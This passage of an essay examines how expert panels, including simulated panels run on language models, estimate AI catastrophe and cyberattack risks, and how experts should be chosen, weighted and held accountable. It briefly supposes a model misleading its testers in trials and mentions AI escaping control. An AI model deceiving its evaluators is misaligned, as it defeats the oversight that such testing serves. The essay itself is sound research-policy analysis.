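Instead, the team compared its results with those on forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent, "within an order of magnitude". That is a lenient standard here, because estimates of 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other but fall on opposite sides of the 10% line.

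The qualifications tend to get lost when the results reach a wider public. The paper describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", as though this had been measured. MIT adds that most established risk-management frameworks would call such a probability intolerable and require action. The paper cites guidelines from two American dam-building agencies to support a similar statement. Dam engineers have many past failures to learn from, so it isn't obvious that a limit written for their estimates should apply to an average of opinions about AI.

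### A chain of estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI tried to avoid vague questions by breaking a risk into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors to estimate the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into a network, move around in it and encrypt the files.

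Suppose 50 gangs each attack 200 small firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The yearly damage is 50 × 200 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $50 million. If AI raises each factor by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $253 million. Experts who would hesitate to guess the total can give an opinion on each factor, and readers can see which factor they dispute. But errors multiply too, so if every factor is double its true value, the total is 16 times too high.

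Murray and colleagues built nine such models, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by states. They first used crime statistics and past cases to estimate each factor without AI. Then they asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the system could solve on one of two standard hacking tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws.

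To answer these questions, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or in similar studies, and nine accepted. Murray and colleagues call this a convenience sample, which means that they took the people they could get. They followed the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea, Hemming and other researchers developed. It has four steps:

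1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The experts discuss the answers and the reasons for them. At SaferAI they did this online, and superforecasters led the discussion.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. The analysts combine the second set.

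The nine experts covered only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small businesses, because the workload was heavy. That model has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 estimates with reasons in each round. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts the work for one model at up to a month part-time, for people who understand both AI and cybersecurity.

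### Pooling whole experts

When a risk estimate is the product of several factors, the analyst has to decide whether to average the experts' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 successful attacks costing $10,000 each and another expects 100 costing $100,000 each. Both expect $10 million in damage. An analyst who averages the factors first gets 550 attacks at $55,000 each, or about $30 million, which is three times what either expert expects.

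Murray and colleagues avoided this with a program that picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's answers, multiplies them, and repeats the process many times. The resulting distribution is a mixture of nine complete views. The procedure prevents Livermore's mistake with linked numbers, at least where the mistake would come from combining different experts' answers in one calculation.

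The program picks each expert with the same probability, so each contributes one ninth of the result. One expert seems to have ignored the estimate for a world without AI and gave a figure only a third as high for attackers who had AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor. Even so, a minority of very high estimates accounts for most of the expected damage, since the mean of the human experts' distribution lies above its upper quartile.

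The experts did simple calibration exercises as training, but these did not affect the weights. Murray and colleagues explain that no objective data link an AI system's score on a hacking test to the success of real attacks. Nobody can run a controlled trial in which a state's spies attack their targets with and without AI.

That rules out scoring experts on the target questions, but they could have answered calibration questions about last year's typical ransom payment or the share of break-ins that defenders stopped. However, criminals publish little, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and Murray and colleagues found that sources often give widely different values for the same statistic. An expert might then get less weight for disagreeing with a number that was wrong.

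The team did measure whether each expert gave wider ranges when far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. On a scale where 1 means they always did, the nine experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Like reciprocal scoring, this measure compares experts' opinions with one another, and Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth.

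They also tested one of the cybersecurity experts who reviewed their starting figures. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. Other panels could usefully copy this test, although one reviewer and three false figures prove little.

A better test may come from the forecasts themselves. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues say that one model predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also want to register predictions before other researchers run experiments on how much AI helps attackers. If they do, some of today's target questions could become calibration questions within a year or two.

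### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. The team wrote descriptions of five imaginary specialists, told Claude to answer as each of them, and had one human expert check the results for implausible figures.

For the ransomware model, the team could compare simulated experts with real ones. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated panel's. The choice of panel mattered far more here than most choices of weights do. Some simulated estimates were also inconsistent, with a smaller increase for a more capable AI than for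 a weaker one.

Simulated panels are attractive mainly because they can take long tests. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models for every role in a Delphi study, including the mediator who summarises the discussion. They hid known results from three hacking benchmarks and asked panels of five simulated experts to estimate each hidden result from the remaining ones. This produced 73 questions, compared with about ten for a typical human panel, and they could repeat the questions for every model they tried.

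Estimates from the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results. The estimates became nearly useless when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, so the panels had relied on knowledge of particular systems. That knowledge is legitimate evidence, but the models may also have remembered the answers. This is less likely for two of the three benchmarks, which came out after both models' training data ended.

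The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these were not meant as 90% ranges. If they had been, the worst of them would have received almost no weight under Cooke's method, as most human experts' ranges do.

Predicting a test score from 20 similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do. People's skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another either, and testing on 73 easy questions doesn't show that it does.

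### When human panels disagree

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with the human panels in three published studies. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in writing malicious software, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel was within 5 points of one group. It was closer to that group than the two human groups were to each other, but it is hard to call the simulated panel accurate when equally qualified people disagreed so much. A regulator who hired only one of the groups would not have known about the disagreement.

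The comparison with SaferAI's ransomware panel showed that a question was badly worded. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. Livermore took years to discover a similar fault in its questionnaires and had to interview its experts again. With simulated experts, the analysts could read the reasons given, correct the question and run the panel again straight away.

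The third comparison was with the 2019 ice-sheet study. Under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm by 2050, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz found that models and people agreed best near known data and least in distant or open-ended forecasts. A government would want a panel on AI catastrophe to help with forecasts of the second kind.

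### Whose views a language model stands for

Simulated experts that run on the same language model are not independent. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 after the mediator's feedback. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Giving five personas equal weight therefore comes close to giving one language model all the weight. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the disagreement between models, or the first-round spread, as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread.

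A simulated panel can't serve two of the three aims that Cooke and Goossens distinguish. It isn't a census, because nobody has counted how common its views are among experts, and it isn't a political consensus, because a persona described as a Kenyan regulator would not represent Kenya. It could serve the third aim, rational consensus, if the parties agreed beforehand to trust whichever model did best on a relevant test. Performance weights would be easier to apply to models than to people, since the test can be long and no expert's reputation is at stake. Lorenz and Fritz nevertheless combined their panels with equal weights.

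Accountability is harder to arrange. Lorenz and Fritz stress that analysts can inspect every prompt, reason and revision, which makes a simulated panel more transparent than most human ones. But a model can't answer for its advice before a parliament or a court, so somebody would have to adopt the figures as their own, as SaferAI's human reviewer partly did. The models also come from companies whose products the panel is assessing, a conflict of interest that a persona can't declare. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated the risk to be lower than the humans did. That isn't evidence of bias, since the humans' estimates may have been too high, but a regulator could reasonably insist on models from several companies.

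SaferAI's work and Scalable Delphi aren't fully independent of each other, either. Fritz is a co-author of both.

### A legal demand for methods that nobody has agreed on

Regulators have started to ask for estimates of this kind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to society. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that Measure 3.3 of the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what those methods are. California's SB 53 law and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also leave the methods mostly open.

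Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. In nuclear power and aerospace, they argue, engineers can list the ways a system may fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, so analysts can't be sure their list is complete. For catastrophic risks, experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists at all. Performance weights can help only with the numbers, so they can't correct the panel's estimate if all the scenarios leave out the way a disaster actually happens.

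Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, disclosure at several levels of detail, and institutions that can keep risk models up to date. Updating matters because SaferAI's figures for "current" AI date from October 2025. Four of the paper's 11 co-authors work at SaferAI, whose method is one of the two the paper compares, so this is partly an assessment by insiders. To their credit, they are candid about how much remains unsolved.

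Murray and colleagues designed their method with the Code's main risks in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and they don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as lost jobs. They hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected damage, as American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

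The Code's requirement already applies to the companies, though. A developer that uses expert elicitation to meet it would normally recruit the experts, write the questions and choose the weights for an assessment of its own product. The EU's scientific panel can advise the AI Office on the result, but only if the company discloses its method. Suppose the limit were $1 billion in expected yearly damage, and a human panel estimated $3 billion while a simulated one estimated $300 million. The company could defend either figure as long as "state of the art" has no definition.

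## Who is an expert, and who answers for the weights

Even with a precise legal definition of "state of the art", somebody would still have to decide who counts as an expert and justify the experts' weights to the public. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, whether some citizens' votes should count for more than others'. John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century English liberal, wanted every citizen to have at least one vote and educated citizens to have more.

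### Knowing better and being in charge

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know. In this argument, political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects that someone may be right about what to do, but "what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy".

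In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund agrees with Mill that a well-educated population will rule more wisely, other things being equal. But if only some people are educated, they may share a bias that cancels the benefit of their schooling. Governments could correct for race, class and gender by giving the extra votes that Mill proposed to a balanced sample of the educated. A doubter could still suspect that this sample contains too many racists, which nobody can test in practice, or has some distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification that none of them could reasonably reject, and he thinks such suspicions are reasonable given how governments have used tests of competence. Literacy tests kept many poor Black citizens in the American South from voting until Congress banned them in 1965.

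Calibration questions are a much better test of expertise than a university degree, because they measure something close to the skill the panel needs. They could still favour a group with a hidden bias, such as company staff who know next year's AI systems best and also profit from them. The organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet study made the kind of correction Estlund describes when they lowered the cutoff to let in the London workshop. Estlund's doubter would next ask about age, gender and scientific school.

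The objection also applies to equal weights if their defenders claim that equal weights give wiser answers. Estlund says that nobody can defend equal votes on that ground beyond reasonable dispute, and he leaves open whether votes should be equal at all. Whoever selects a panel has also judged its members more competent than everyone else before weighting anyone. Equal weights are therefore easier to defend as fair treatment of the groups on a panel than as the more accurate method.

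Estlund also borrows Aristotle's point that the best student in a class would probably do worse on a test alone than together with the next few best, even though the others are weaker on average. This counts against an optimised cutoff that gives one expert all the weight. But it doesn't show that everyone deserves equal weight, since the weaker students could contribute to the discussion and let the best ones decide. Cooke and Goossens similarly say that an expert with zero weight still has value.

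### When advice becomes a decision

On Montserrat, officials had no fixed threshold, so one could answer Estlund by saying that the panel advised and didn't rule. That answer is weaker under the 10% rule, because the panel's figure determines whether companies must pay for safety tests, and the figure depends on the weights.

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that any standard for picking the most competent people will be partisan and widely disputed, so people whom it gives less power have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a country with many different outlooks, citizens normally either have no reason to make a habit of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. For example, two citizens might be equally sensible in trusting scientists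 who disagree about whether to fear losing control of AI.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable, in a way that avoids the objections about bias and disagreement. If they are right, a panel could get its authority from elected representatives. A legislature could debate and adopt the weighting method and the 10% line before the panel met. The weights would then bind people because their representatives had chosen the method, and the experts' scores would only be used to apply it.

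That works within one country, but it doesn't help people elsewhere, who never voted for the legislature and would also suffer if an AI system caused a global disaster. A government could also keep the final say by allowing ministers to depart from the panel's figure if they publish their reasons, though this would make it easy for them to set aside a figure they dislike.

### Values inside a risk estimate

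According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), Christiano has proposed that citizens choose the aims of society and legislators work out the means, because ordinary citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to judge the means themselves. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, calls this "reliability democracy", since it needs mechanisms that make expert input reliable. Performance weights would fit this arrangement. The public would decide how much risk to accept, the panel would estimate the risk, and calibration questions would test only how well the panel estimates.

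The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that anyone can divide the work so cleanly. In her dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), she describes how conventional accounts assume that experts supply neutral facts and citizens supply values. According to *Judging the Science*, a review of her later book in Issues in Science and Technology, she finds something "intrinsically unstable" in the partnership between democracy and expertise, because experts who claim knowledge that others lack can end up making the decisions.

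In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander discuss a government that wants to regulate a poison. Someone has to decide whether to count only economic costs or also who bears them, which measures of health to use, which effects are bad, and whether saving money justifies some damage to the environment. Holst and Molander still think these choices can be separated from measuring the effects, which is a fairly technical job once the choices have been made.

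AI panels often leave the value questions unsettled. The MIT team defined catastrophe to include a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the collapse of democracy. Whether these are equally bad is a moral question, but anyone who estimated the probability of catastrophe had to accept the grouping.

The 10% line is also a value judgment. If safety tests would certainly prevent the harm, and preventing it is worth L times what the tests cost, then tests are worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1/L. A 10% line implies that preventing the harm is worth ten times the cost of the tests. Someone who thinks it is worth 50 times the cost should draw the line at 2%. The three sets of weights in the earlier example gave about 4%, 15% and 29%, which are all above 2%, so the choice among them would not change that person's decision to require tests.

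### Can calibration questions score values?

Calibration questions can't score a definition of harm or the choice of a line, because neither has a true answer. Values can also affect the probabilities experts give. An expert who believes that the chance of a disaster is 10% might say 20%, because underestimating it would be much worse than overestimating it. If the same expert exaggerated on the calibration questions, too many true answers would fall below the expert's medians, and their weight would drop.

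Performance-based weights offer no protection against an expert who slants only the answer to the target question. Calibration questions can therefore reveal a general habit of exaggeration, but not exaggeration that comes from fear of a particular outcome.

Values also enter before any expert gives a number. Holst and Molander recall the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. An expert who gives a probability does not have to accept or reject a hypothesis, but the possible consequences of error also matter earlier. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to show that they matter when scientists choose their methods, describe their data and interpret the results. Philosophers of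 science call this danger of being wrong *inductive risk*.

Something similar could happen on an AI panel. Suppose a model seems to mislead its testers in three of 100 trials, but two of those cases could be misunderstandings. A researcher who worries most about missing a danger would report three cases, and one who worries most about false alarms would report one. If the analysts then give every expert the researcher's paper, the whole panel starts from the same figure, and neither equal nor performance-based weights can undo the researcher's choice.

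In *The role of values in expert reasoning*, Douglas (2008) says that experts should use their values only to weigh the importance of uncertainty, and should not let their politics decide. The public can then argue separately about what the evidence indicates and which errors it is willing to risk. For an AI panel, this would mean asking each expert how they classified doubtful evidence, then rerunning the estimate with the other classification. That seems more useful than scoring the experts' values.

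Magnus (2013) points out that an expert can report either their own view or the dominant view among their colleagues. The seismic committee asked for the two separately. Magnus thinks either report may be enough for someone who is only curious, but not when policy depends on the answer. A minister who has to act also needs to know what happens if the expert is wrong.

Some philosophers would give part of the job to moral experts. Holst and Molander quote Peter Singer, who argued that someone who knows moral concepts and has ample time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. They accept a version of this, but don't regard other people as morally inferior. A moral philosopher could help an AI panel spot value questions hidden in its definitions. But nobody could give that philosopher a calibration score, so the panel would have to rely on other philosophers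 to judge their competence.

Pamuk would bring in citizens instead, by adapting the *science court*, an older proposal in which professional scientists would settle factual disputes for policymakers. In an essay for The Page 99 Test (2022), she calls the older version elitist and technocratic. In her version, a jury of citizens considers facts and values together. The jury would give non-binding advice, for example on whether to reintroduce wolves to Yellowstone National Park, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024).

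A citizen jury would be well suited to deciding what should count as a catastrophe and at what probability the government should act, but poor at judging how likely AI is to help someone make a biological weapon. If it made those decisions before the panel met, nobody could accuse it of tailoring them to the panel's answer.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Jurors, like ministers, face what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the "novice/2-experts problem", in which two experts disagree and the listener knows too little to judge the dispute directly. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their past record.

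Hearing experts argue gives a novice only limited help in judging who knows more. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them, and may reasonably take this as a sign of greater knowledge. But people can learn to debate smoothly, and Goldman warns that polish is a bad guide. Online fluency has probably made that warning more relevant to AI, where the best-known figures are often good performers.

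Credentials show that established members of a field approve of someone. They do little to settle who is an expert on AI, because the established members of different fields approve of different people.

### Why the number of experts proves little

Goldman's analysis of numbers is the most useful part for weighting. A novice who hears that expert X believes a claim should multiply the odds of the claim by this ratio:

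P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

Suppose X would believe that a certain AI model can help amateurs build a biological weapon with probability 0.8 if it can and 0.4 if it can't. X's belief is twice as likely if the claim is true, so learning of it should move a novice from 10% to about 18% confidence in the claim. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently, the novice should move to about 31%. But if Y follows X's opinion nine times in ten whether or not it is true, Y's agreement has probability 0.9 either way, and the novice should stay at 18%, even if a hundred followers like Y agree.

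Averages don't account for this. Equal weights gave about 15% for the three experts who said 1%, 5% and 40%. If four followers of the 40% expert joined the panel and repeated that estimate, the average would rise to 29%. Four followers of the 1% expert would instead lower it to 7%, and the 10% rule would no longer apply.

Performance weights don't solve the problem, because followers who copy all their leader's answers also copy the answers to the calibration questions and so earn the same weight. With weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the combined figure was about 4%. Adding four copies of the 40% expert, each with the same score as the original, would raise it to just under 10%. An organiser has to deal with shared sources of opinion when choosing members, because neither weighting method corrects for them afterwards.

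### Interests and records

Interests are easier for outsiders to check. Goldman cites a review of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a strong reason to look at who employs and funds an AI expert. Holst and Molander caution, though, that someone with a financial interest can be right and someone without one can know very little.

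Goldman is more worried about a bias that a whole field shares, because colleagues with the same bias will vouch for each other. A field may leave out some viewpoints altogether, or exaggerate its findings to win funding from rival fields. Outsiders find such bias very hard to detect.

Goldman thinks that past records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of them, even though judging the answers seems to take an expert, because a claim that laypeople can't assess at one time can be obvious to them later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't.

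This is a good philosophical defence of calibration questions about the near future. People who knew nothing about AI in 2022 can now check who gave a high probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They still need some help, because "a score of 90% on MATH" means little to someone who has never seen the test.

In Goldman's strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a subject and can work out true answers to new questions. In his weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it, but might still be wrong about the main questions. Degrees and publications are mostly evidence of expertise in the weak sense. Good forecasts on the test are evidence of expertise in the strong sense, but only for the kind of question that was forecast.

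### Which people are experts on AI

*AI safety* researchers mostly study how advanced systems could escape control or help people cause mass harm, while *AI ethics* scholars mostly study discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and other harms from systems already in use. The two groups overlap, but they disagree about which dangers deserve attention, and each has some reason to doubt that the other's specialists should decide the priorities.

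This disagreement became public in 2026, when Tucker and colleagues and Salvaggio, writing from the ethics side, criticised the UN panel's emphasis and its definition of AI. Critics can also point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where many of the experts had links to effective altruism. Supporters of the safety researchers can answer that those experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and that an audit of today's products reveals little about systems that don't exist yet.

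The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a way to sort these claims. As Holst and Molander explain, Collins and Evans separate *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to understand what its practitioners say and do. They also recognise that people can gain expertise without scientific training, by dealing with a problem for years. By this account, an engineer who trains large models has contributory expertise in training them, and a good civil servant or journalist may have interactional expertise in it. A benefits adviser who has spent five years contesting automated decisions has practical expertise in how those decisions affect people.

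None of this makes any of them an expert on AI in general, which is hardly a single subject. The table shows what each group could offer a panel, what outsiders should check, and how analysts could test it.

| Group | What they know best | Interest or bias to check | Possible calibration question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | How models behave in tests for dangerous abilities | Funders and colleagues who share their fears | How often will next year's leading models mislead testers in a standard trial? |
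| AI ethics scholars | Harm from products in use | A career spent criticising those products | How much will a product's error rates differ between groups of people in the next audit? |
| Company staff | How firms train and test models | Salaries and shares | What will the next model score on a new test? |
| Affected people | What a system does to them and their neighbours | A stake in the outcome | How many automated refusals of benefits will officials overturn on appeal? |

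Panels of this kind could use performance weights within each subject. A safety researcher who did badly on the questions about benefits would lose influence over the estimate of wrongful refusals but keep the weight they had earned on dangerous abilities. Testing everybody on scores in programming or mathematics would leave the ethics scholars and the affected people with little or no weight because they lacked knowledge they never claimed to have.

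People would still disagree about how much attention or money each subject deserves, and equal standing for the groups makes sense there, as it does in the UN panel's choice of topics. Affected people have an especially good claim to a seat because they will bear the consequences, whether or not they know more than others. Estlund's argument weakens another common reason for including them, their supposed special insight. He says that victims' insight is as open to dispute as that of the educated, because damaging experiences may distort judgment as well as inform it.

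Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, would expect the boundary to shift with each panel. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of committees that advise American regulators, describes how scientists and officials negotiate over which questions count as scientific. She found that advice holds up best when that negotiation succeeds. An AI panel that presents its advice as "the science" without showing how it drew the boundary invites the excluded side to attack the whole report.

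### When both sides have good records

Holst and Molander, two social scientists in Oslo, distinguish disagreement caused by mistakes from *reasonable disagreement*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Competent and careful people can disagree because the evidence is complex or because they weigh it differently. Citizens then need to know whether a disagreement is reasonable or comes from a mistake.

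Calibration scores can help a panel interpret a dispute between experts, even if it doesn't use them as weights. If one side keeps missing the true answers by a wide margin, its errors may explain the dispute. If both sides do equally well, as in the 2022 tournament, the disagreement is more likely to be reasonable. An equal record doesn't prove that every estimate is sensible, but it is a good reason to publish both positions instead of picking a winner based on small differences in scores.

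### Who has to answer

Holst and Molander see the central problem as accountability, or how people who can't check an expert's reasoning can still make sure the expert does the job properly. They describe three groups of mechanisms for doing this.

One approach is to regulate how experts behave. Rules can require them to use scientific methods, argue openly and publish their background material. Officials can review their performance and refuse to reappoint people who have a bad record or a stake in the matter. Performance weights similarly reduce the influence of experts who perform poorly, but they do so faster and within a single panel.

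Another approach puts experts' judgments before different audiences: their peers, other disciplines, civil servants, interested groups, the legislature and the public. Experts must explain their assumptions and say what they don't know. Assigning weights can't replace these explanations. A member whose estimate gets 60% of the weight should have to explain it to the rest of the panel and to an outside reviewer.

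The last group concerns working conditions. Holst and Molander consider a report by a single author very risky, because people who reason alone look for arguments that confirm what they already think. Teams do better if their members think differently, and can do worse if they don't. This finding is awkward for the Classical Model, which gave one expert all the weight in a third of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Discussion with the other members may have improved that expert's thinking, but the final figures still came from one person.

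Holst and Molander also warn that balance between nationalities or interests doesn't automatically bring different ways of thinking. They criticise the European Commission for treating the two as equally important, and for assuming that more democracy always improves the quality of advice. The UN panel's members come from many countries but have largely read the same work, so they may not differ much in how they think.

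### Names, scores and codes

Publishing each expert's name with their answers and scores lets others check nearly everything. Journalists can see whether company employees gave the lowest estimates, and later readers can see who was right. Publishing this information also fits the first of Cooke's four principles, scrutability and accountability.

Most experts in past studies scored badly, so a panel that published scores by name would probably mark most of its members as failures, and distinguished people would probably stay away. Those who joined might adjust their answers to please an employer or avoid ridicule, and a case like L'Aquila would give them another reason for caution.

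There is some evidence that publicity changes what people say. Holst and Molander cite several scholars who found that it can lower the quality of deliberation. Two of them, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, studied the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings on interest rates. Members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. Publishing AI experts' scores is different from publishing central bankers' transcripts, but the pressure would be similar.

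Anonymity lets experts speak freely, but it also means nobody can connect a careless or self-interested estimate with the person who gave it. Some researchers therefore recommend keeping the discussion confidential and publishing all the evidence that went into it. Studies using the Classical Model usually disclose a little more, listing the experts' names and the estimates without matching them.

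An AI panel could publish every answer and score under a code for each expert, list the expert's type of employer, and give an independent auditor the key linking codes to names. Readers could then see whether company staff as a group gave lower estimates, and the auditor could identify an expert if there were serious evidence of misconduct. But if a panel of nine had only one company employee, anyone could work out who that was, so small panels would have to choose between publishing employer types and protecting members' anonymity.

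Pamuk's other proposal would be easier to carry out. She wants advisory committees to be able to publish minority opinions instead of a unanimous recommendation, so that the public can see the uncertainty, the dissent and the value judgments. Members might or might not sign theirs. An outlier expert with a weight of 1/100 could then at least explain in print why they think the other members are wrong.

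### Reproducible or easy to explain

Mill wrote that extra votes should rest on grounds that the ordinary voter "can comprehend", so that people with less influence could understand why. Equal weights easily meet this standard, but they also make it easy to overlook the choice of panel members, which can change the result as much as the weights can. Outsiders cannot reproduce that choice unless the organisers explain why they turned people down.

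Anyone with the data can recompute the Classical Model's weights, but few members of the public will follow a sum of logarithms and a chi-square distribution. Analysts can explain the main idea more simply: "We asked ten questions with known answers. This expert's ranges missed once and that expert's missed six times, so we trusted the first one more." People could judge whether that was fair, although this explanation leaves out the cutoff and how analysts chose the questions.

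Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that people rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding their reasons, and would be much worse off if they couldn't. By the same argument, citizens needn't follow the weighting formula as long as people they trust have checked it. Independent checking is therefore essential, but it failed for the 2013 ice-sheet study, whose critics couldn't reproduce even the equal-weight averages.

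### Balanced membership in American law

Equal weights conceal the choice of panel members, which the United States regulates for federal advisory committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, reproduced in the General Services Administration's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work they have to do. It also requires their advice to come from independent judgment, without improper influence from special interests or whoever appointed them.

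The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the balance rule clearly binds committees set up by Congress. It covers committees in the executive branch only "to the extent" that it is applicable, and the Act never defines that extent. GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011) asks agencies to write down how they will achieve balance on the committees they choose to create, so outsiders at least have a document to criticise.

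Courts have rarely enforced balance, because judges say the text has no clear standard to apply. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, five consumer organisations and a senior citizens' group sued because a food-safety committee had no consumer representatives. The trial court dismissed the case, saying the groups had no specific evidence that the committee neglected their views, and they also lost on appeal. Campaigners who sued over an AI committee full of company employees would probably get the same result.

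The balance rule concerns who sits on a committee, so it doesn't prevent an analyst from giving a balanced committee very unbalanced weights. Federal rules also exempt meetings at which officials ask for people's individual advice. An agency could argue that this exemption covers an expert elicitation because the experts are interviewed privately, even if the agency then publishes one combined figure that looks much like group advice.

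AI panels should copy the American distinction between representatives and experts. A representative speaks for a recognisable group, such as farmers or manufacturers. Someone appointed for their expertise should serve as a *special government employee*, whom officials review for conflicts of interest. In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised agencies for appointing scientists as "representatives" of their fields of expertise because the label let them avoid this review, and the government's ethics office agreed.

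The distinction also settles much of the argument about weights. A member who speaks for a company, a trade union or a country has no reason to take a calibration test, and the group they represent should get the same say as other groups. A member who sits as an expert should declare their interests and accept being tested. An employee of an AI company could serve in either role, but the panel should decide which before it asks for any estimates, and should tell the public.
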